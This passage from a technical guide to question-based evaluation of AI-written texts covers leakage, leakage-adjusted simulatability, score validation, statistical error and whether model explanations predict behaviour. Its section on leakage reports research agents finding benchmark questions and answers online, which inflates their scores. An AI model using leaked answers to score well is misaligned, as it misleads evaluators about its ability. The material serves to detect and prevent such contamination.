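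The number of bits also depends on the model that supplies the probabilities. *Priced Guidance* (2026) measured 87 short summaries of research ideas. Their median surprisal was 1,147 bits under the language model GLM 5.3, whereas gzip, an ordinary file-compression program, needed 5,832 bits on its weakest setting. Models that predict text better don't always produce better scores. Larger versions of GPT-2 predicted the SummEval articles better both with and without the summaries, but their scores agreed with the experts no better overall. He and colleagues found that models with 1 to 3 billion parameters could give high probabilities to nonsense, so they mostly used larger models for their estimates.

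A text's surprisal differs from the information it gives about something else. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a model rewrote solutions to mathematics problems as briefly as it could. The rewritten solutions had nearly twice as many bits per character but about 40% fewer bits in total, mostly because the model had cut stock phrases. Neither figure shows whether a student would learn more from the rewritten solutions, and a page of random letters would have more bits than either version.

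A model's word probabilities can be misleading for questions about the world. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) points out that they reflect what people write, or what makes a good reply, and not how likely something is to be true. Models have tended to describe bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention that a banana is yellow. A model trained to give the best answer should also put nearly all its probability on that answer, even if it has only a 60% chance of being right. Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model to state its probabilities, which is also the safer way to get forecasts from a model reader. Word probabilities are appropriate when the task is to predict words, as in the Shannon game.

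None of these measures can show that a claim is true unless the source is accurate. If the water survey names the wrong stream, a summary that repeats the mistake predicts the survey better than one that corrects it. In theory, mutual information can be high even when a summary contradicts its source. A system that reversed every yes-or-no claim would preserve all of the information, since a reader who knew about the reversal could undo it, but other readers would believe the opposite of what the survey found.

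Many long answers have no single source document. The evaluator could instead measure how well a report on the reservoir helps a model predict a reliable document that the writer never saw, such as an engineer's inspection published a month later. *Cmprsr* (2025) does something similar with shortened text. It measures a model's average surprisal on a summarising task when the model has the full text, the shortened version or nothing. When the text was cut to half its length, surprisal was still close to that for the full text. The unseen document works like a set of held-out questions, and the evaluator who chooses it must likewise decide what readers need to know.

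## Finding and controlling leakage

Readers can answer correctly for reasons unrelated to how informative a text is. Suppose the model that wrote the reservoir report had found the engineer's twenty questions online. It could have answered only those and left out everything else. Subtracting a baseline wouldn't reveal the problem, because the newcomer did learn the twenty answers from the report. But the score would no longer indicate how useful the report is to people with other questions.

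This is one of five common leaks, and each needs its own test and repair:

| Leak | Test | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The writer saw the questions | Look for them in its search logs | Keep the questions private and restrict its searches |
| The questions or their source were in its training data | Compare scores on published and new questions | Write questions from newer sources |
| The wording gives the answer away | Have a model answer from the wording alone | Rewrite or drop the question |
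| News of the outcome was already out | Date the facts that the writer used | Use saved web pages or events still to come |
| An explanation restates the output | Have a reader predict the output from the explanation alone | Score leaking and non-leaking explanations separately |

### Questions the writer has seen

Question leakage occurs when the writer has access to the held-out questions or their answers. Tan and Guo tried to prevent this by hiding their true-or-false statements from the public and the models they tested. They also replaced any request that an online forum had already answered well, since a model could have copied the answer.

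Secrecy matters more when the writer can search the web. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, tested research agents on six public sets of medical questions and checked their search logs for three levels of leakage:

1. The search results include a site that hosts datasets or exam questions. A program detects this by matching web addresses against a list.
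2. A page that the agent opens contains the question or the passage behind it. A program measures the longest stretch of text that the page and the question share.
3. The page also gives the answer, as judged by a language model. On one set, this judge found 83% of the cases that people had marked and raised no false alarms.

On MedMCQA, an older question set, the agent Tongyi Deep Research found the answers to about 24% of the questions. It got 97.5% of these right, compared with 84.4% of the questions where a suspicious site only appeared in its search results. In a smaller check on another question set, Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions.

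The effect on overall scores is less certain. Wang and colleagues estimate it at up to 4 percentage points on 149 questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. This matches the difference between the agent's accuracy on all 149 questions (24.8%) and on those with no suspicious site in the results (20.8%). But 4 points is about six questions, and the agent found explicit answers to only three. On another set, MedQA, accuracy was lower on all questions (91.3%) than on those with no suspicious site (92.8%). The groups of questions probably differed in difficulty. A better test would have the writer answer the same requests twice, with the leaking pages blocked the second time.

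Forums and revision sites copy exam questions, so blocking a few well-known data sites isn't enough. It's safer to let the writer search only a fixed collection of pages that the evaluator has checked.

### Questions in the training data

A writer may have learned in training which stream supplies the reservoir, and it should use that knowledge. It is a problem if the training data included the exam, because the writer can then choose facts to match the questions. Restricting its searches doesn't prevent this.

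Evaluators can rarely inspect a model's training data, but they can have the people who wrote the exam write new questions of the same kinds. Suppose readers of the model's reports answer 80% of the published questions correctly and 60% of the new ones. The model may have seen the published questions in training, or the new ones may be harder. To help tell which, evaluators can run the same test on a model trained before the exam came out. If readers of that model's reports also score 20 points lower on the new questions, the new questions are probably harder.

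A writer that has memorised the document behind the questions also has an advantage, because its report will tend to include the same details. The evaluator can avoid this by writing questions from documents published after the writer was trained.

A developer's stated training cutoff isn't a reliable guide to what is newer than the model's training data. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents that month, though it could have guessed because newspapers were already discussing a visit in October. Paleka and colleagues recommend allowing a few months after the stated cutoff, or using the model's release date, which is a firm limit unless the developer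 later adds news to the model's standing instructions.

### Wording that gives the answer away

If the wording of a question reveals its answer, readers do well even before reading, so the measured gain from reading is too small. Having models answer the questions without the source, as described earlier, identifies most of these questions.

A forecasting question can also leak its answer by being resolved before its deadline. Suppose an evaluator in 2026 collects questions that already have answers, and one asks whether the council will restrict garden watering before 2040. The answer must be yes, because a "no" couldn't be certain until 2040. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset, and at least 10% in another, had resolved early in this way. Evaluators can prevent this leak by using only questions for which every possible answer could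 be confirmed by the time of the test.

Questions generated from news articles have a related problem, because news mostly covers things that happened. One question was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Nobody would think to ask that beforehand, so the detail suggests the answer is yes. On one set of yes-or-no questions generated from news, even weak classifiers were right more than 80% of the time.

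An evaluator can run the same test by training a simple classifier on the wording of some questions and trying it on the rest. Adding similar questions with the opposite answer helps, but Paleka and colleagues found that the added questions were still unnaturally specific. Questions that people wrote before the event avoid the problem.

### Events that the news had already reported

Events can take months or years to happen, so evaluators often use past events and limit the writer to information from before a cutoff date. Date leakage occurs when later information still reaches the writer. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, distinguish feature leakage, where the material supplied to the model contains later information, from parametric leakage, where the model learned the outcome in training.

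Feature leakage often comes from search engines. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, searched for evidence on about 390 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, using date filters to exclude anything published after each question opened. At least one page directly revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. They found four causes:

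- **Updated pages.** A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
- **Links to newer articles.** A 2016 article about North Korea had a snippet beside it about a missile launch in December 2023.
- **Wrong dates.** A page marked as last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- **Missing events.** A timeline of relations between the United States and Iran up to 2025 included no war, so a reader could infer that there hadn't been one.

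El Lahib and colleagues then had the open model gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 events. Its average Brier error was 0.244 without any pages, 0.242 with pages free of later information, and 0.108 with pages that revealed the answer or strongly hinted at it. Nearly all of the apparent benefit of searching therefore came from leaks. All 93 questions had at least one page that revealed the answer, so the effect would be smaller on a typical set. But a writer that uses such pages can pass the leak on to its readers, and the evaluator would then credit the writer with foresight it didn't have.

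The order of search results can leak later information even when the pages themselves contain none. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a filter for pages from before December 2018, and the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only during the pandemic.

A second filter can check what the pages contain. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan et al., 2026) tested four models on 300 questions about past events, using either a date filter alone or a date filter plus a model that removed results containing later information. The models scored 12.7 to 16.4 points higher on a 100-point scale with only the date filter. In the main test, which used both filters, all 27 model configurations scored within 11 points of each other, so the choice of filter could matter more than the choice of model. Leakage explains only part of the difference between filters,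 because the second filter also removed some legitimate material, such as schedules of future events.

The filtering model didn't see the questions or their answers. If it had, it might have removed legitimate evidence just for pointing to the right answer. In an audit of 10,000 results that had passed both filters, 1.37% still contained later facts.

An outcome can also become public before its recorded date. Ma and colleagues set the cutoff one day before each question's official resolution date, but for a question about Monaco, a race report had already appeared by then. The cutoff should come before the first public report of the outcome.

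Another approach is to check the writer's reasoning instead of its sources. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, split a model's explanation of its forecast into separate claims and found the earliest date at which each was public. They also estimated each claim's influence, $\phi_i$, which is the average change in the forecast's score when the claim joins the others, over all possible orders. The contaminated share of the reasoning is

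$$\frac{\sum_i |\phi_i|\,\ell_i}{\sum_i |\phi_i|},$$

where $\ell_i$ is 1 if the claim became public after the cutoff and 0 otherwise. If a leaked claim has an influence of 0.3 and two legitimate ones have 0.1 each, the share is 60%, although only one claim in three leaked.

With date-filtered search, the share was 4.7% to 13.1% for three models. Removing leaked claims and searching again for legitimate evidence reduced it to 0.8% to 1.8% and lowered accuracy (one minus the Brier error) by at most 1.5 points. To find where the leaks came from, Zhang and colleagues used a control group of questions that resolved after every model's training cutoff. For these questions, the share was below 1% without search and 17% to 19% with date-filtered search, so the leaks came from the pages the search returned.

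This method only catches leaks that appear in the model's reasoning, and later knowledge can improve a forecast without appearing there. Comparing models with different training cutoffs, as Li and colleagues did, is a better test for parametric leakage. The test is most convincing if each model's forecasts get worse for events just after its own cutoff.

Telling a model to ignore later events only partly works, and it seems to fail most often with famous events. In the same study, this instruction closed 91% of the gap between known and unknown events in business, but only 33% in politics and geopolitics. The most reliable fix is to use events that haven't happened yet. If waiting for them takes too long, the evaluator can use events from after the release of every model involved, and limit searches to copies of web pages saved before the outcome.

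### When stating the answer empties the test

A reservoir report should state which stream supplies the most water. If a reader answers that question correctly because the report gives the answer, the report has worked as intended.

An explanation of a model's behaviour can give away the model's output by itself, which is called label leakage. Suppose a model reads laboratory results and labels water samples as safe or unsafe, and the held-out question is which label it gave to a particular sample. The explanation "I labelled it unsafe" lets any reader answer correctly but reveals nothing about the model's reasons. "The nitrate level is above the legal limit" gives a reason, which could also help the reader predict how the model will label other samples.

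An explanation can leak the output and still be good. For example, "I labelled it unsafe because the nitrate level is above the legal limit" reveals the label but also gives the reason for it. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* that human explanations leaked the output in about 85% of cases for a set of commonsense questions, and about 97% for a set about whether one sentence follows from another. Discarding every leaking explanation would leave very few to evaluate.

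### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Hase and colleagues proposed a score, known as LAS, for how much explanations improve simulatability, meaning how well an observer can predict a model's outputs. For each example $i$, the reader predicts the output three times, and each prediction counts as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong:

- $b_i$ is the result from the input alone, which serves as the baseline.
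- $k_i$ is the result from the explanation alone. If it is 1, the explanation counts as leaking.
- $a_i$ is the result from the input and the explanation together.

The score is the average gain within each group, followed by the plain average of the two groups:

$$\text{LAS}_0 = \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,k_i=0}(a_i-b_i), \qquad \text{LAS}_1 = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,k_i=1}(a_i-b_i), \qquad \text{LAS} = \frac{\text{LAS}_0+\text{LAS}_1}{2}$$

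Here $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of non-leaking and leaking explanations. Suppose that 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise the reader's accuracy by 0.40, while the other 10 add nothing:

| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gain | (90 × 0.40 + 10 × 0) / 100 | 0.36 |
| LAS | (0.40 + 0) / 2 | 0.20 |

The leaking explanations are 90% of the total but only half of the adjusted score.

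The reader in the study was T5, a language model that the researchers trained to predict the other model's outputs. During training, they sometimes hid the input or the explanation so that T5 would learn to predict from either one alone as well as from both. On the commonsense questions, T5 predicted 92.3% of outputs correctly with explanations from one model and 90.1% with human ones. Judged by accuracy alone, the model's explanations were better, but their LAS was −1.3 points, compared with 14.7 for the human ones.

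### Weaknesses of the adjustment

When few explanations don't leak, each of them has a large effect on the score. In the example above, if one of the ten had helped the reader correct a wrong prediction, LAS would have risen from 0.20 to 0.25. One more correction among the 90 would have added less than 0.006. If individual gains have a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups, the standard error is

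$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{0.5^2}{10}+\frac{0.5^2}{90}} \approx 0.083,$$

compared with 0.05 for the plain gain. If every explanation leaks, LAS is undefined, because $n_0$ is zero.

Hase and colleagues' own checks show some of this instability. In one dataset, people explained whether one sentence follows from another, and about 97% of their explanations leaked. LAS for these explanations was 4.3, 1.7 and 5.3 points in three training runs, and −1.1 with a different model as the reader.

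The leaking and non-leaking groups are also unreliable. A reader guessing among three options is right a third of the time, so some uninformative explanations count as leaking. T5 also missed some leaks. When the researchers took its place as the reader for 600 examples, they could predict the output from 87 of the 214 explanations it had classed as non-leaking.

LAS can still reward restating the output. An explanation that gives the output away nearly always leads to a correct prediction, so $\text{LAS}_1$ is roughly the share of outputs the reader couldn't predict from the input alone. In the example, the whole score of 0.20 comes from leaking explanations. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this on another version of the commonsense questions. Sentences that merely stated the answer had an LAS of 0.51, compared with 0.37 for human explanations. In *Logical Satisfiability of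 Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (Sia, Belyy and colleagues, 2022), a model's explanations scored 0.068 when it generated them from the output label alone and 0.047 when it generated them from all the relevant information.

Measures that ignore leakage are also flawed, because they can reward text for stating the answer. *REV* (2022) describes one such measure, Rationale Quality, which is the gain in predicting the correct answer. On a set of true-or-false questions, Jiang and colleagues found that it gave 0.41 to sentences that stated the answer and 0.14 to human reasons.

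When groups are small, evaluators can report $\text{LAS}_0$ and $\text{LAS}_1$ separately, with their sizes and confidence intervals, and collect more non-leaking explanations if the interval for $\text{LAS}_0$ is too wide. They can also replace the yes-or-no leakage check with the probability that the reader assigns to the output after seeing only the explanation. Hase and colleagues used this probability to divide explanations into 2 to 100 groups, and the scores usually changed by less than one point. Grouping by probability makes the result less dependent on where the line between leaking and non-leaking falls, but it can't help if nearly all explanations leak heavily.

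Jiang and colleagues instead try to remove the effect of the leaking words. A small model finds words that give away the answer, and a second model rewrites them to suit each possible answer. The researchers then train the reader on all the versions, so that it learns to ignore the words that change. On the true-or-false questions, human-written reasons scored 0.115 by themselves and 0.119 with the answer added, while the answer alone scored 0.038. The scores correlated at 0.36 with human ratings of individual explanations. But the method could discard real reasons. If almost every unsafe water sample has too much nitrate, for example, the small model might treat "nitrate" as a leak.

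Sia and colleagues avoid the problem by changing the input based on the explanation and checking whether the model's output changes as it should. If the model labelled water "unsafe" because of high nitrate, lowering the nitrate figure to a legal level should change the label, as long as nothing else is wrong with the water. An explanation that only repeats the label, such as "I labelled it unsafe", doesn't identify anything in the input to change. Their method only covers questions about whether a statement follows from given information, and it relies on a language model to rewrite the statement correctly.

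## Checking that the score can be trusted

Even when nothing has leaked, a weak reader or too small a sample can make a score misleading. Before comparing models, the evaluator should check whether the scores agree with independent judgments and whether texts of known quality get the expected scores.

### Agreement with independent judgments

Sander and Dietz made the first of these checks on EXAM in 2021, using 16 systems from a shared task run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Each system received the titles and section headings of middle-school textbook chapters, such as "Darwin's Theory of Evolution", and built an article for each chapter by choosing and ordering 20 paragraphs from a collection of five million Wikipedia paragraphs. The systems did not see the chapters' text or the questions that came with it.

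The exam's 2,320 multiple-choice questions covered 131 of these requests. The program that acted as the reader turned each option into a statement, searched the article for support and picked the best-supported one. If it found no support for any option, it left the question unanswered, which counted as wrong. A system's score was the share of correct answers, averaged over its articles.

NIST's assessors had separately judged how relevant the systems' paragraphs were for 55 of the titles. EXAM's ranking of the systems correlated with the official rankings at about 0.74, and ROUGE's at about zero. EXAM's Kendall's tau, another measure of agreement, was 0.56 to 0.57, which means that EXAM put about 78% of pairs of systems in the official order. Sander and Dietz also spent an hour writing ten questions of their own, and the scores on these still correlated with the official ranking.

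Much of this agreement comes from four weak systems that finished last in both rankings. Calculated from the published ranks, the correlation is 0.75 for all 16 systems but only about 0.45 without those four. The other 12 had EXAM scores between 0.14 and 0.17, with standard errors of about 0.01, so the exam could hardly distinguish them.

Including weak systems often inflates the correlation between automatic scores and human judgments. *DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of automatic and human rankings in which Kendall's tau was 0.89 for 75 systems but 0.51 for the best 20. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) estimates that ROUGE's correlation with human judgments is near zero among systems with similar scores. An evaluator comparing strong models should therefore calculate the agreement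 for strong models only.

Agreement can also depend on which model wrote the questions. Li and colleagues ranked 59 report-writing systems twice, once using Claude's questions and once using Llama's, then compared each ranking with one that used human questions. Kendall's tau was 0.73 with Claude's questions and 0.32 with Llama's. Ten of the systems had used Llama and a similar list of questions to write their reports, and Llama's questions inflated those systems' scores.

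### Why a good ranking doesn't validate single scores

Suppose one writer's reports are really 5 points better than another's on every request, and each report's score has a random error with a standard deviation of 15 points. Over 131 requests, the errors mostly cancel out, and the better writer gets the higher average more than 99% of the time. But on any one request, the better report gets the higher score only 59% of the time. Scores for single texts can therefore be nearly useless even when rankings of systems correlate strongly.

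An automatic score can agree with human judgment much better when ranking whole sets of answers than when ranking single answers. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) describes an automatic method that lists the facts a good answer should contain and marks which of them each answer includes. When NIST's assessors edited the lists and did the marking themselves, their ranking of 45 sets of answers agreed with the automatic one at a Kendall's tau of 0.89. When the answers to each request were ranked separately, the average was 0.49. The paper calls the method inadequate for debugging individual answers. In one test of QAEval, Deutsch and colleagues' exam for summaries, scores correlated with human ratings at 0.93 for systems but 0.33 for single summaries. The *KnowledgeGain* simulator had the same weakness on individual topics.

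An evaluator who plans to use the score on single texts, for instance to choose the better of two drafts, should test it on single texts. The standard for the test is how well people agree with each other. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts in the study by Xu and colleagues agreed at 0.40 in economics and 0.65 in history when choosing the better of two long answers. Tan and Guo's postgraduates also agreed only modestly. Model judges are a poor substitute for people when two texts are about equally good. In tests by Fan and colleagues, GPT-4o labelled as ties only 9% of the English pairs and 15% of the Chinese pairs that people had called ties.

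### Texts with known outcomes

Another check is to run the exam on texts whose scores should be predictable. The table gives the expected accuracy on three-option questions for a reader who knows nothing about the reservoir but trusts the text.

| Text | Expected accuracy | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A blank page | 33% | The reader has prior knowledge, or the wording gives answers away |
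| A report on another topic | 33% | As above, or the text changes how willing the reader is to guess |
| The report with its words shuffled | Little more than 33% | The reader is matching keywords |
| The report with its facts reversed | Near 0% | The reader is ignoring the text, or the questions miss the changed facts |
| A gold text | Near 100% | The reader is weak, or the questions or key are faulty |

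If the reader has prior knowledge, the evaluator should replace the 33% with the measured baseline. The first two texts should then produce a gain of about zero.

Shuffling the words in a report can remove facts from it. If the words of "The north stream supplies more water than the west stream" are shuffled, readers can no longer tell which stream supplies more. Shuffling whole sentences or paragraphs leaves such facts intact, so it only tests whether the exam is sensitive to the report's organisation.

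The evaluator can reverse a fact by replacing the north stream with the west stream throughout the report. A reader who believes the report will then do worse than one who has read nothing. A model that still names the north stream is probably using information it had before reading the report. If people take this test, the evaluator has to give them the correct facts afterwards.

Xu and colleagues used a similar control on models that read experts' comments about two answers. The comments no longer said which answer they referred to, so the models had to work it out. The smallest model scored 0.36. Swapping the two answers should have sharply lowered its score, but it still scored 0.37, so it had probably not used the answers at all.

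When the program read the gold text, which was the original textbook chapters, it answered only 17% of the questions correctly, although guessing among four options would give 25%. The best systems also scored 17%. Sander and Dietz suggest dividing each system's score by the gold text's, which gives the top system 1.03. That score means only that the program handled the plainer wording of the system's articles slightly better, not that the articles taught more than the textbook. EXAM's scores can thus help to rank systems, but they are a poor measure of how much a student would learn.

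### Repeated marking and different readers

If the same test gives different results when repeated, small differences between models' scores don't show which model is better. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (Chanhnourack, 2026), an audit from September that was revised in October, examined this problem using a benchmark of 500 questions about a user's past conversations. A program selects conversations that seem relevant to each question, a language model reads them and answers, and GPT-4o marks the answer. The program sees the questions when it selects the conversations, so they aren't held out, but the reading and marking work as they do in a reader test.

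The best reader, Claude Opus, got 479 answers right in one run and 475 in the next. When GPT-4o marked the first run's answers a second time, it changed two marks from right to wrong and one from wrong to right, which made the total 478. A rival system's published score is 478, so the audited system ranks above, level with or below it depending on the run and the marking.

Which reader scored higher also depended on the marker. With GPT-4o as the marker, Claude Opus led GPT-6.1 Sol by 479 to 474, but with Claude Sonnet 5.5, Sol led by 471 to 469. The reversal came from 30 questions that the conversations didn't answer, and the reader was supposed to say that they didn't. Neither lead was large enough to show which reader was better.

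GPT-4o had passed every control with known right and wrong answers, typically 12 of each per run. Such controls show that a marker can handle clear cases, so checking its consistency on borderline ones requires marking the same replies at least twice.

On the same conversations, scores ranged from 93 for the weakest reader to 479 for the strongest. The four strongest scored between 465 and 479. Some readers had tools or extra instructions that others lacked, so not all of the variation comes from the models themselves. Anyone publishing a score should therefore state the reader's exact version and settings.

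The audit also shows that controls need a large enough sample. Chanhnourack tried a new reader setting on 60 questions that the system had been answering correctly, and all 60 answers stayed correct. On the full benchmark, the setting scored 15 and 9 points lower in two runs and made about 3.4% of the previously correct answers wrong. A sample of 60 has a 13% chance of missing a fault that rare ($0.966^{60} \approx 0.13$), and bringing the chance below 5% would take 87 questions. Testing on the 60 questions did reveal a worse fault in a step meant to correct the reader's mistakes. That step fixed 3 wrong answers but made 11 of 58 right ones wrong. Testing it only on wrong answers would have missed this.

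### How many questions the sample is worth

Answers to questions about the same text are correlated. If a report leaves out the section on the streams, its readers will probably get every question about them wrong. Ten questions on one report therefore provide less information than ten questions on ten reports.

A formula from survey research, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language models, gives the size of the loss. For $N$ texts with $m$ questions each and a correlation of $\rho$ between answers about the same text, the equivalent number of independent questions is

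$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Nm}{1+\rho(m-1)}.$$

With 200 texts, 10 questions each and a correlation of 0.2, the denominator is 2.8, so the 2,000 questions carry as much information as about 714 independent ones. At 60% accuracy, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4/714} \approx 0.018$, and the 95% interval extends 3.6 percentage points either side of the score. Treating all 2,000 questions as independent would give a standard error of 0.011 and an interval of 2.1 points either side.

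Adding texts helps much more than adding questions:

| Texts | Questions per text | Equivalent independent questions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 714 | 0.018 |
| 200 | 20 | 833 | 0.017 |
| 400 | 10 | 1,429 | 0.013 |

At this correlation, one text can never be worth more than five independent questions, however many the evaluator asks.

The correlation has to come from the data, because it varies widely. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for two reading tests with several questions per passage. Allowing for the correlation made the error 3.05 times as large on one test and 1.10 times as large on the other. Miller's formula is

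$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_i (s_{ic}-\bar s)\Big)^2},$$

where $s_{ic}$ is the score on question $i$ about text $c$, $\bar s$ is the average score and $n$ is the total number of questions. If every text has the same number of questions, this amounts to treating each text's average as one observation.

The formula tends to understate the error when there are fewer than about 50 texts. For small samples, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) offers a Bayesian model instead. Asking a reader the same question several times doesn't add independent questions, so the evaluator should average those answers before calculating the error. If each person reads several texts, answers from the same person are also correlated, and the analysis has to allow for correlation within both texts and readers.

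Two writers should answer the same requests so that the evaluator can compare them request by request. Some requests are harder than others, but this variation largely cancels out when the evaluator takes the difference between the two writers' scores. If each writer's score has a standard error of 0.018 and their scores on the same requests have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls from 0.026 to 0.018. With 200 requests, the evaluator has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 points. Detecting a difference of 3 points would take about 585 requests.

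Comparing many models increases the risk of a false finding. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs at the 5% level. At least one pair appeared to differ in 19% of the simulations. Dividing the 5% threshold by the number of pairs reduced this to 4%. On real answers from six models, 5 of the 15 pairs seemed to differ before this correction and 3 afterwards. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies this kind of correction across all pairs and can estimate errors by resampling whole groups of related questions.

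### Length and reading time

A longer text can answer more questions and still be worse for someone in a hurry. Say report A has 1,000 words, report B has 4,000, and people read 250 words a minute:

| Reading time | Correct after report A | Correct after report B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 60% | 35% |
| 16 minutes | 60% | 80% |

B scores higher when readers have unlimited time, but A scores higher when they have four minutes, because they get through only the first quarter of B.

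The evaluator can set a length limit for the writers or a time limit for the readers. A length limit is simpler and also works with model readers. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026), for example, describes a shared task that limited some reports to 2,000 characters and others to 10,000, and averaged the two groups separately. A time limit also rewards a writer for putting the main points first and making them easy to find. Readers should know the time limit in advance, since people skim when they have little time.

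Dividing the gain by reading time is a poor alternative. In *KnowledgeGain*, it put tweets ahead of news articles, even though students learned less than half as much from the tweets. Scores at two or three fixed reading times let people choose the text that suits the time they have.

If readers reply in their own words, the length of the reply also affects the score, because a longer reply has more chances to include the right answer. On a second memory benchmark, Chanhnourack scored replies by the words they shared with the answer key. In one run, supplying more conversations and instructions appeared to raise the score by 2.0 points when the whole reply counted, but the change was −0.04 points when only the final answer line counted. Multiple-choice questions and requests for forecasts avoid this problem.

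### Reporting checklist

Published results should include:

- the requests, the exact version and settings of each writer, and how many texts it wrote per request
- who or what wrote the questions, how many there were of each type, and how the evaluator filtered them
- the steps taken to keep the questions from the writer, and the result of any search for leaks
- the readers, their instructions, and whether they could look back at the text
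- the baseline, the final score and the gain, with the scoring rule and any floor on probabilities
- the scores of the blank, unrelated, shuffled, reversed and gold texts
- the agreement with human judgments, separately for writers and for single texts, and the agreement of people with each other
- how much the scores changed when the evaluator repeated the reading and the marking, and when the reader came from another model family
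- the number of texts as well as questions, with standard errors that allow for the correlation within texts
- the difference between each pair of writers on the same requests, with its interval and the number of pairs tested
- the length of the texts and the reading time, with scores at a fixed limit
- the individual answers and marks, so that others can recalculate the results and compare new models on the same questions

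## Testing whether explanations help predict a model's behaviour

Held-out questions can also be about the model that wrote the answer. For example, a model might label water samples as safe or unsafe and explain one of its labels. An evaluator then changes some of the sample's details, asks a reader to predict the model's label for the new version, and runs the model to check the prediction.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) calls this counterfactual simulatability, where a counterfactual is a changed version of an input. A good explanation should be general, so that readers can use it to predict the model's answers to other inputs, and precise, so that those predictions are right. For example, if a model answers that dolphins swim because all aquatic animals do, readers will expect it to say the same of starfish. If it answers that starfish don't swim, the explanation was imprecise.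 Later studies also subtract readers' accuracy without the explanation from their accuracy with it.

### The procedure

The largest of these studies is by Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. Applied to the water samples, its procedure would be:

1. The model receives a sample from a well, with 60 milligrams of nitrate per litre. It answers "unsafe" and explains that the legal limit is 50.
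2. The evaluator picks a similar sample, from a stream, with 40 milligrams.
3. A reader sees the first sample, the model's answer and the second sample, and predicts the model's next answer.
4. The reader predicts again, this time with the explanation as well.
5. The model labels the second sample, and the evaluator scores both predictions.

The reader already knows the first label in step 3, so an explanation that only restates it adds nothing. The study could therefore use a plain gain instead of leakage-adjusted simulatability.

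If the second input is too different from the first, the test measures what the reader knows about the model's other beliefs. Suppose a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains this by comparing their weights. Whether it will also answer that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill depends on its estimate of the bill's weight. Creating the second input by automatically changing one feature can also produce impossible cases, such as a patient in her thirties who reached menopause after 40. Mayne and colleagues avoided both problems by using real records that differed from the original in at most two features.

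Most of these tests use questions with two possible answers. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) extends them to free text, where nobody can predict the exact words. For example, if a model explains that a news summary should include the key event, readers can predict that its summary of an article on the 2024 Olympic opening ceremony will mention the ceremony.

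### Eighteen models explain their decisions

In February 2026, Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of inputs, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six datasets contained records about people, and the models had to predict outcomes such as heart disease, diabetes or whether an employee would leave. The seventh contained dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups. Five models acted as readers, including four of the 18. The table shows the readers' average accuracy for the models with the lowest and highest gains, followed by three of the strongest models at the time:

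| Model explained | Without explanation | With explanation | Gain in points | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 10.8 | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 8.1 | 28.4% |

Every model's explanations helped on average. Very small models did worst, but there was no clear trend beyond a modest size. The results varied more between datasets, from a normalised gain of 42.8% on diabetes to 6.0% on the car dilemmas. On the dilemmas, explanations from all four Gemma models made predictions worse, including those from the 4B model that did best overall.

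No explanation could bring the normalised gain to 100%, because the models sometimes gave different answers to the same question. For Qwen 3 32B, a reader who always predicted its most common answer would have reached 77.8%. The measured gain was 35.6%, so inconsistency accounts for only about a third of the shortfall from 100%.

Part of the gain came from correcting a bias in the readers, who tended to assume that a changed input meant a changed answer. When the answer had stayed the same, Qwen 3 32B as a reader wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time without the explanation and 20.4% with it. An explanation could have this effect just by drawing attention to features that haven't changed.

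To test whether any plausible explanation would work as well, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanations with ones from a different family of models that had given the same answers. The normalised gain was 30.2% to 35.9% with a model's own explanations and 28.0% to 33.2% with the replacements. The difference was between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points in every family, so the replacements provided about 88% to 95% of the benefit.

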